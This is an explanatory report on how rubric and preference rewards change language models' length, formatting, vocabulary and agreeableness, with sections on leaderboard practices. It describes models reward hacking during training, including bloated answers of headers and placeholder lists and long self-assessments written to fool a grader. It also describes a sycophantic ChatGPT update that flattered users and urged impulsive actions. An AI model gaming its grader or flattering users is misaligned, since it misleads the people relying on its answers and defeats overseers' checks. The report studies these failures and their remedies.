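Over the course of training, answers to the same prompt that earned more presence-based credit tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had almost no relation to this credit (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

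This affects how to interpret the fall in factual correctness. The judges' instructions based that score on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. A longer answer would therefore score lower even if each sentence was as reliable as before. The instructions also listed conciseness and relevance as qualities, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a short, accurate answer. The judges had no rubric for the particular prompt, but their general criteria penalized what the training had encouraged.

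The experts checked only single criteria, and no patients or doctors compared the complete answers, so it isn't known how many of them would have agreed with the judges who lacked the rubric. The experiment does show that two reasonable-looking sets of instructions led the same AI models to opposite verdicts, and that training raised the score under one set while lowering it under the other.

It also doesn't establish that the rubrics' balance caused the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second model on better-balanced rubrics, and they had only one run in each setting. The conflict was milder on HealthBench prompts, where judges with the rubric preferred the trained model in 68% of untied cases and judges without it preferred the original in 57%. But the same trained model answered these prompts, so the milder conflict doesn't show that training on HealthBench's criteria would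 have avoided the problem.

### Removing criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues saw reward hacking when they trained models with RubricHub and used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They tested the models on new prompts and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in medicine, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. In science, every answer from late in training reached the maximum length.

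A remedy called rubric dropout removes a random share of the criteria at each training step and calculates the reward from the rest, with no extra grading. The same criteria apply to all 16 answers to a prompt, so the comparison stays fair. Opening every answer with a tidy summary no longer guarantees a model credit for being well organised.

| Qwen3 8B, steps 400 to 600 | Claude's average score in medicine | Claude's average score in science |
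|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% removed | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% removed | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Removing about 60% in medicine did slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered what mattered.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In science, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 with half the criteria removed. The peaks differed little, at 31.2% and 31.5% in medicine and 67.5% and 69.8% in science. A developer who could check progress with a strong grader would get most of the benefit by stopping at the peak.

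The smaller gains may also be chance. Nearly every setting was run only once, but the 4-billion-parameter medical model was run twice with about half the criteria removed. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric, and the paper's main table reports only the higher result. A two-point gain in medicine is therefore hard to distinguish from chance, while the seven-point gain in science is more convincing.

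Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together. If two criteria reward the same behaviour and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the model usually still earns credit for that behaviour. Removing them as a block raises the chance that both disappear to 50%. Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across all six combinations of field and model size. However, the largest gain came from the later pair of runs of the 4-billion-parameter medical model. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

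Neither version changes the balance of the rubric. If 90% of the weight rewards things an answer contains, a random half of the criteria will on average have the same balance. Claude also graded against a rubric, so its scores can show that the training grader was lenient, but they would not necessarily fall when answers become bloated.

### Attacking the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to repair the rubric before training begins. One AI model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault. In their example, the rubric checks only whether the answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A second model confirms that the fault is real, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The system then regrades the faulty answer to make sure it loses points, while another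 check protects the criteria that already worked. The process can repeat for up to seven rounds.

The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Averaged over nine sets of pairs, rubrics that an AI model wrote directly gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best alternative method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible faults and did not write a faulty answer.

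The repairs barely lengthened the rubrics, with the average number of criteria rising from 4.36 to 4.66 on one group of tests. Long lists of required facts encourage long answers, so making existing criteria more precise has an advantage over adding new ones.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained models on the repaired rubrics and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares their answers with a fixed rival's. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's win rate rose from 27.7% to 39.6%. After adjusting for answer length, it rose only from 28.9% to 33.6%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues take the remaining gain as evidence that the model improved by doing tasks properly rather than by writing more, but the adjustment removed about 60% of the gain. For a smaller Qwen model, the gain was nearly the same with and without the adjustment.

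The researchers did not track reward hacking during training, so this evidence is indirect. The outcome also depends on which faults the second model rates as serious. The paper's examples are factual errors, and a judge that favors thorough answers might not penalize three unnecessary paragraphs.

### Adding penalties

When a rubric rewards only what an answer contains, the most direct fix is to subtract points for faults. Viswanathan and colleagues did something close to this after their early models started writing overviews of a response instead of the response itself. They added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, that the answer address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and in a tone that suited the context.

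Mahmoud and colleagues describe a study by He and colleagues (2025), which found models writing long assessments of their own answers to fool the grader. The study proposed criteria to penalise such tricks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

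In the medical example, a criterion that deducted 3 points for unnecessary material would change the winner if the grader judged the long answer padded. The long answer would then score 11/18, or 0.61, and the short one would score 12/18, or 0.67.

But a penalty works only if the grader can apply it. A grader needs to do little more than read an answer to see whether it mentions a second cause, but must know the subject to check that it contains no false statements. The penalty's weight matters too. In Mahmoud and colleagues' training rubrics, some criteria against particular faults carried 5% of the weight, and the model met them less often after training, with credit falling from 59.4% to 53.0%. The researchers list giving such criteria more weight and adding new negative ones as future experiments.

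Too many penalties could create the opposite problem. Suppose the medical rubric had 11 points for good features and 11 for avoiding faults. A blank answer would avoid every fault and score 11/22, or 0.50. An answer that earned 5 points for stating the diagnosis but lost 6 of the 11 points for avoiding faults would score (5 + 5)/22, or 0.45. Training on that rubric could teach a model to say as little as possible, even when a patient needs a diagnosis.

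## What does training on these scores do to a model's style?

Training on rubrics nearly tripled the length of answers from Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model. Training on votes and other preference labels can change a model's style similarly, even when raters only slightly prefer a feature. The preference can grow when a reward model learns it from the labels, and again when a language model trains on the reward model's scores.

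### From labels to rewards

To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and add a layer that outputs one number for each answer. They then train it on preference pairs. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small. For one pair, it is

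loss = −ln σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a lead into a probability of winning. If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer is ahead by 1, and rises to 1.31 if it is behind by 1.

Suppose the data includes 100 pairs in which the only difference is that one answer has a list, and raters chose the list in 60 of them. The reward model can lower its loss by adding a bonus to every answer with a list. As with the formatted egg answer, a bonus of 0.405 minimizes the average loss, lowering it from 0.693 to 0.673. A bonus of 2 would raise it to 0.927, because the loss would increase sharply on the 40 pairs in which raters rejected the list. If raters had chosen the list in all 100 pairs, nothing would limit the bonus, since a larger one would always reduce the loss.

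Labels from an AI judge can strengthen the preference for longer answers. Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with people's on a public set of conversations. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they had chosen the longer answer, but often picked the longer answer even when they had chosen the shorter one. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels would probably learn a larger bonus for length than one trained on people's labels.

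### How a small bonus grows

Developers next train a language model to write answers that earn high rewards. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which could otherwise drift into odd text that happens to score well. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, describe the goal of this training, which is to maximise

average reward − η × distance from the original model

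The number η sets the strength of the penalty. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / η), then rescales the results to add up to 1.

A list bonus of 0.405 therefore multiplies the odds of a list by exp(0.405 / η). If η is 1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5, and a model that used lists in 20% of its answers would use them in 27%. If η is 0.1, a value that Zhang and colleagues used, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and the same model would use lists in about 94% of its answers, even though raters chose lists only 60% of the time. The actual change may be much smaller, because real training usually stops short of the ideal solution and rewards for content also affect the result.

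### Formatting in votes and in matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues studied formatting in both votes and trained models. In 49,865 Arena votes, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Preferred answers were also more likely to contain bold text, lists and exclamation marks. The gap in length was larger in GPT-4's choices on AlpacaEval, where preferred answers averaged 325 words and rejected ones 239. As with the training labels that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, these averages don't show whether answers were preferred for their formatting or for better content.

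To isolate the effect of formatting, the researchers took answers that contained a formatting feature and removed only that feature. They made 200 pairs of original and edited answers for each feature and used them to test GPT-4 Turbo and several reward models. The reward models included FsfairX, which was trained on a mixture of public preference data; OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases; and ArmoRM, which scores several qualities and then combines the scores.

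| Share of pairs won by the version with the feature | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |

Ties count as half a win. The paper's detailed counts imply 71% for GPT-4 Turbo on lists. All four favoured bold text but differed on emojis, so the style that training produces depends on the reward model. OffsetBias's developers had retrained it to reduce bias but had not targeted formatting, and it favoured lists more than FsfairX did.

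Bold text could also reverse a ranking. In one example, two solutions to a problem about a building's shadow both gave the correct length, and GPT-4 ranked the more rigorous one above the plain one. After the researchers put some of the plain solution's words in bold, GPT-4 ranked it higher.

No people judged the matched pairs, so the evidence about human voters in this work is only the correlation in the Arena data.

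### A few hundred pairs of lists

Zhang and colleagues then tested how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They started with up to 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers that GPT-4 had rated, and deleted every example with the formatting they were studying. They added a few pairs in which the formatted answer won and trained a separate reward model on each mixture.

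| Formatted pairs added | Reward model favours the list | Reward model favours bold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

Adding 0.7% means adding about 500 pairs at most, and most of the effect on lists came from the first hundred or so. The researchers had deleted all the lists from the other 99% of the data, so the added pairs were the only direct evidence about lists, and the list won in every one. As in the example where lists won all 100 pairs, nothing in the data limited the bonus. In an ordinary dataset, pairs in which the list lost would offset some of the effect.

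### Training on fixed and fresh answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have a language model write several answers and keep the one that scores highest, which needs no further training. When Zhang and colleagues did this with a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as the number of candidates grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

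The researchers also used this reward model to train a version of Llama 3 that had learned from example answers but not yet from preferences. In one run, the starting model wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst answer to each prompt. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), training the model only on this fixed set of answers to make the best more likely relative to the worst.

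In a second run, the researchers split the prompts into three rounds, and the newly trained model from each round wrote the answers for the next. A third run used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which scores fresh answers throughout training. Fresh answers let a preference build on itself, because a model that has started to use more bold text will write some answers with even more of it, and the reward model scores those higher still.

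| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 30.0% |
| DPO on a fixed set | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO in three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 30.7% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 30.6% |

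With fresh answers, the model reached about the same level of formatting after 20,000 prompts as it did after 60,000 with the fixed set. Formatting and win rates rose sharply, while mathematics scores moved by only a few points and sometimes fell. The higher win rates may partly reflect better answers, but they may also reflect the added formatting. AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4, strongly favoured bold text in the matched pairs, and the win rates are adjusted only for length.

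Style is easier to change than correctness partly because the model already produces the alternatives. If 27% of answers contain a list, and lists occur independently, a set of five will include answers with and without one about 79% of the time. Training can then make lists more likely. If the model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem, all five attempts will be wrong about 95% of the time, leaving no correct answer to reinforce. The model can also use lists in answers to almost any question, but it has to solve each new problem separately.

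A model's style can change a lot even when nobody plants biased pairs in the training data. Zhang and colleagues also measured two models that other teams had trained from the same starting model, using their own reward models. One used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%. The other used bold in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. The starting model already used lists in over a quarter of its answers, and preference training greatly increased that share.

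### Why deletion was not enough

Removing formatted examples from a reward model's training data may not stop it from rewarding formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model without such examples, and it still preferred bold text in 57.5% of matched pairs. This is weak evidence of a remaining bias, because with only 200 pairs the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 64%. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote more bold text and more lists after they trained it with that reward model.

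Deletion only removes evidence that lists are good, whereas Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterexamples added evidence that lists are worth nothing. The reward model was built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used lists in more than half of its answers, so the reward model may have been biased toward them from the start. It may also have rewarded qualities that often come with lists, such as step-by-step coverage. In that case, the trained model would write more lists even if the reward model ignored the bullets themselves. Zhang and colleagues did not test these explanations.

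A reward model trained on the full data scored the response with bold text higher in 89% of matched pairs and the response with lists higher in 92.5%. Deleting the formatted examples brought both figures close to 50%, but it also removed 57% of the training pairs and lowered accuracy on RewardBench, from 98.3% to 92.2% on ordinary chat and from 71.4% to 64.4% on harder chat questions.

A reward model with two scores, one for quality and one for format, worked better. The researchers trained the sum of the scores to predict the labels and added a loss term that pushed the quality score's correlation with bold words and list items towards zero. They then used only the quality score, which rated the response with bold text higher in 50.5% of pairs and the one with lists higher in 53%, with almost no loss of accuracy on RewardBench. When they ranked eight models with a corrected reward model,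 Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from third to first and Llama-3-70B from second to fifth, but they didn't ask people which order was better.

### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues had already noticed a similar effect on length in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained a small Llama model with PPO on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human labels, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). When they compared only answers of similar length, just 2% of the increase in reward remained. The share was 27% for a set of chat conversations and 53% for technical questions.

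They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the learned reward model. On the chat conversations, the rates were 64% with the length formula and 63% with the learned reward model. In these settings, the learned reward models added little improvement over the length formula.

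Extra length alone was not enough to win comparisons, however. On WebGPT, training on the length formula raised the average answer to only 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model raised the average to 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the original model led the trained model to add useful description instead of repetition.

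The longer answer won only 55.7% of the labelled WebGPT pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned little from most pairs, and the pairs it did learn were mostly easy ones in which the longer answer won.

Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. On technical questions, the resulting model wrote shorter answers, and AI judges preferred them to answers from a model trained on unbalanced data. But on WebGPT the reward model trained on balanced data was barely more accurate than guessing, and on chat it still strongly favoured longer answers.

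### Three reward models and three styles

A larger experiment at NVIDIA confirmed that training can greatly exaggerate a weak preference for length, but found that training need not make answers longer. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 preference pairs from more than 6,400 annotators. The preferred answers were 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones in the three English parts of the data, and 4% longer in the multilingual part.

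The researchers trained one reward model on the English parts and another on the multilingual part. They used each to train a copy of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on fresh answers, and trained a third copy with an older NVIDIA reward model. The table gives averages per answer on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts for which an AI judge grades the answers.

| Reward model | Characters | Headings | Bold phrases | List items | Arena Hard score |
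|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3,020 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 62.4 |
| English | 10,203 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 87.0 |
| Multilingual | 2,946 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 69.8 |
| Older NVIDIA model | 3,558 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 15.7 | 80.7 |

Training with the English reward model more than tripled the length of the answers. When a user asked for a folk tune in a text-based music notation, the trained model's answer also included an explanation of the notation, software recommendations and tips for composing. Wang and colleagues point out that beginners may want this help and that readers can skip what they don't need. In their guidelines, they had also told annotators to consider clarity and formatting, so some of the preference for formatting was intentional.

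The trained models that wrote longer answers also scored higher, but human raters did not compare their answers. The multilingual run is better evidence that preference training can help without adding length, since its score rose 7.4 points while its answers became slightly shorter.

A separate test of the reward models suggests that the labels caused some of the difference. When both answers were short, each reward model scored the correct one higher about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was long and the correct one short, the rate fell to 59.8% for the English reward model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one.

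Some of the extra length may come from other differences between the training runs, though. The English run's model had trained for 430 steps, compared with 90 for the multilingual run and 100 for the third, although its steps were smaller. Each run also used different prompts. The labels don't explain every detail of the style either. In the multilingual data, the preferred answers had 76% more bold phrases, but the model trained with the multilingual reward model used slightly fewer than before.

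### Agreement with the user

Preference training can also affect how readily a model agrees with people. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that five AI assistants were regularly sycophantic, giving answers that matched a user's beliefs instead of the truth. In existing preference data, people were more likely to choose an answer that agreed with the user's views. Training an assistant to score well on a model of these preferences sometimes made its answers less truthful. Agreement is partly a matter of tone, but it also changes the content of an answer when the assistant confirms a false claim.

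*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested whether preference data explains sycophancy, using three preference datasets, including Arena votes, and accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the effect varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This makes preference data a weaker explanation for sycophancy than the 2023 results suggested, since a rater who rewards agreement with a correct claim is not rewarding flattery. A reward model could still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

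### "Nuanced" and other overused words

Training can change a model's vocabulary as well. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared the Base version of a small Llama model, which had only learned to predict text, with the Instruct version, which had further training, including DPO. Both continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The Base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the Instruct model 51.4 times.

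Juzek and Ward found 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more often than the Base model. All but one were also more common in its text than in the abstracts' real endings. The earlier training text can't explain the overuse by itself, because the Base model had learned from that text without overusing these words. But the Instruct model had learned from example answers and safety training as well as preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preferences.

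Juzek and Ward tested preferences directly by recruiting 400 people, mostly from Africa because companies often hire raters in the Global South. Participants compared two versions of the same abstract that were similar in length, one with more of the overused words than the other. After excluding nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the researchers had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the version with more of the overused words in 52.4% of these ratings, equivalent to a 17-point lead on Arena's scale.

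Even this small preference may be due to chance. The main test treated each rating as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allowed for this, and its figures imply a 95% interval from about 49% to 55.5%. The paper calls that result significant, but the test compared 52.4% with 0% instead of 50%.

When the wordier version contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, people chose it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put readers off, but they noticed the pattern only after collecting the data. They had also removed texts containing "delve" and 20 other notorious AI words, so the experiment didn't test them. There is strong evidence that further training changes vocabulary, but only weak evidence that raters' taste in words causes the change.

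### Familiar answers and lost variety

If raters prefer familiar wording, training can also make a model's answers more alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises this argument from an earlier paper, *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). Annotators tend to favour answers the original model was already likely to write over equally correct alternatives, a tendency the earlier paper calls typicality bias. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would keep the bias, and collecting more labels from similar annotators wouldn't remove it.

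Suppose a model tells two equally good jokes, a familiar one 60% of the time and an unusual one 40%. If raters choose the familiar joke in 55% of comparisons, the odds in its favour are 55 to 45, or 1.22. With η at 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the model's original odds of 1.5 by 1.22 to the tenth power, or about 7.4, so the trained model would tell the familiar joke about 92% of the time. The earlier training text made the familiar joke more common, and the ratings made it dominant.

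The model may still be able to produce the unusual joke if prompted for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, which tries to recover it by asking the model for several jokes with a probability for each, then drawing one at random according to those probabilities.

Other recent work suggests that ratings are only part of the explanation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts that called for an even spread of choices, and the models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. The paper traces this to the training that teaches models to follow instructions, which can include example answers as well as preferences. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that, with some models and datasets, the output is more varied than the text it should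 resemble.

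## How have leaderboards and user ratings changed what companies build?

Researchers can train a model on preference scores and watch its style change, but companies rarely publish enough about a product to show whether ratings shaped it. Meta and OpenAI were exceptions in April 2025, when each had to explain why a model that did well in tests later disappointed people.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

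Early that month, Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, entered Arena in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking puzzled many users, because Maverick seemed no better to them than models ranked below it. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta acknowledged that it had submitted an "experimental chat version" to Arena. The Maverick that people could download was a different model. A press article, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, reports that Meta had "optimized for conversationality" in the Arena version.

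On 8 April, LMArena (now Arena) released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, including the prompts, answers and votes. In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. LMArena also promised to test the public version and said it was updating its rules to make evaluations fair and reproducible.

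In the published battles, the experimental model consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emojis. The public version was more concise and lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

| Version of Maverick | Place on Arena |
|---|---|
| Experimental | 2nd |
| Experimental, with style control | 5th |
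| Public, on 12 April 2025 | 32nd |

Style control, then an optional setting, adjusts for features such as length and formatting. It lowered the experimental version by only three places, so those features probably don't account for most of the 30-place gap between the two versions. Some of the rest may come from tone, which adjusting for length and formatting doesn't remove. The two models may also have differed in substance. A gap in rank can exaggerate a gap in quality too, because many models had nearly equal scores. The Decoder points out that Qwen 2.5, an older model, ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the time.

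Meta replied that it had never hidden the experimental model, whose name included the word "Experimental", and that it had built it to explore ways of optimising chat. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test questions. He said the uneven quality users reported arose because services were still adjusting their set-ups for Llama 4. Those set-up problems could explain some poor answers from the public version, but they don't explain why Meta's entry on Arena had a chattier style.

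### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

Meta had tailored a separate model to voters' tastes, but at OpenAI users' ratings helped change the product itself. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that answered most ChatGPT users' questions, and it turned out to be sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

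The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models on a mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. For this update it added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

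An invented example shows how this can happen even if neither signal changes. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs data scores the flattering one 0.6 points above the frank one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.04 points. If its weight falls to 70%, the flattering answer leads by 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.04 points, and training starts to push the model toward flattery. OpenAI didn't publish its real weights or test each change separately, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but it hasn't been proven to be the only cause.

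OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to check mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which compare a new version, given to a small share of users, with the old one, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage it. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

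The A/B test may have measured users' immediate reactions accurately. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, people had no consistent preference for flattering answers, but they were paid to judge replies to questions the researchers had supplied. A ChatGPT user who presses thumbs-up may be responding to praise for their own idea. Any harm comes after that rating has been counted as a success, when the user acts on bad advice or stops trusting the model.

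By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. The fuller account adds that behaviour problems can now block a release even when A/B tests look good, and that the release process will include sycophancy tests. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some versions early. Neither account includes evidence of how well these promised changes worked.

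### Choosing from 27 versions

Meta had tried other versions of Maverick on Arena besides the one that reached second place. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 27 private models from Meta on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main site. Visitors vote on a private model like any other, but its developer sees the score without having to publish it.

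To find these models, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and repeatedly asked the anonymous models which company had made them. Models can get this wrong, so the counts are approximate. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena, and they say their experience submitting models led to the study.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that private testing inflates scores, because a company can enter many versions and publish only the best result. To test this on the real leaderboard, the researchers entered the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

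LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. This is correct, since each score had a margin of about 20 points and chance alone could easily produce a 17-point gap. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two scores benefits from chance. The 38-point gap between the different versions is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

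The two sides also disagreed about how much a company could gain. Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation, giving about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions' scores would vary. It calculated that the best of 50 versions would score only about 11 points too high after each received 3,000 votes, and that the excess would disappear as new votes arrived.

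LMArena's figure is plausible if the versions differ only by luck. The margins of error on the November 2026 board suggest a margin of about 12 points for a model with 3,000 votes. At that margin, the best of 50 identical copies would score about 13 points too high on average. For the best of 10 versions to gain 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than luck would produce with that many votes.

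New votes remove any advantage a version gained by luck, but a version that won because of its formatting would keep its lead unless the leaderboard corrected for style. LMArena sees selection as a benefit because Arena "helps providers identify their best models". Whether selection is a benefit depends on why voters preferred the winning version, which can't be determined from the score alone.

LMArena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, including image models. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, but a laboratory that builds only one model would gain little from being allowed to test 27.

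After the study, LMArena said it would state explicitly that every developer could test several versions. If a company tested more than 10 in parallel before a release, LMArena would mark the published score as provisional until the released model had collected another 2,000 votes. The extra votes should remove most of the luck from the score, but the company could still choose the version whose style voters liked best.

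### Who gets the prompts and votes?

Developers can also learn from the battles. A company that connects its model directly to Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to the model. When another company hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data from that model's battles. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, compared with a combined 29.7% for 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a combined 8.9% for 41 fully open-source models.

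LMArena objected that the study undercounted open models, saying their real share was 40.9%. The dispute is mostly about definitions, because LMArena was replying to the study's figure for fully open-source models alone. The study's two open categories add up to 38.6%.

Arena also decides how often visitors see each model. On at least one day, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of battles, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. But the policy also gives companies at the top more of the data that could help them stay there.

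Recent prompts can help a developer prepare for the next month's votes. Of the December 2024 prompts that Cohere received from Arena, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Singh and colleagues therefore tested what a developer might gain by training on Arena data. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mixture. GPT-4o then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena Hard, a benchmark whose prompts come from Arena.

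| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena Hard | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on knowledge questions fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. LMArena objects that an AI judge chose the winners, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* still reports the 112% relative gain in its version for NeurIPS, an AI conference, but describes it as a gain on Arena Hard.

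The experiment also doesn't show what the models learned. They may have picked up a style that GPT-4o favors, or they may have become better at the kinds of tasks that Arena's users set. MMLU can't distinguish between these possibilities because it tests knowledge, not the ability to explain, plan or write. Comparing the answers' length and formatting would have helped, as would a test with human readers.

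### First place as an advertisement

A high rank helps a company even before anyone reads the model's answers. At a company event in May 2025, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI research, presented Gemini 2.5 Pro by announcing that it was first in every category of LMArena's leaderboard. Sam Hind, a researcher at the University of Manchester, uses this example in a paper on rankings and attention, summarised by ZDNet Korea. He compares LMArena's user votes to newspaper circulation and television ratings, which those industries use to measure the attention they attract.

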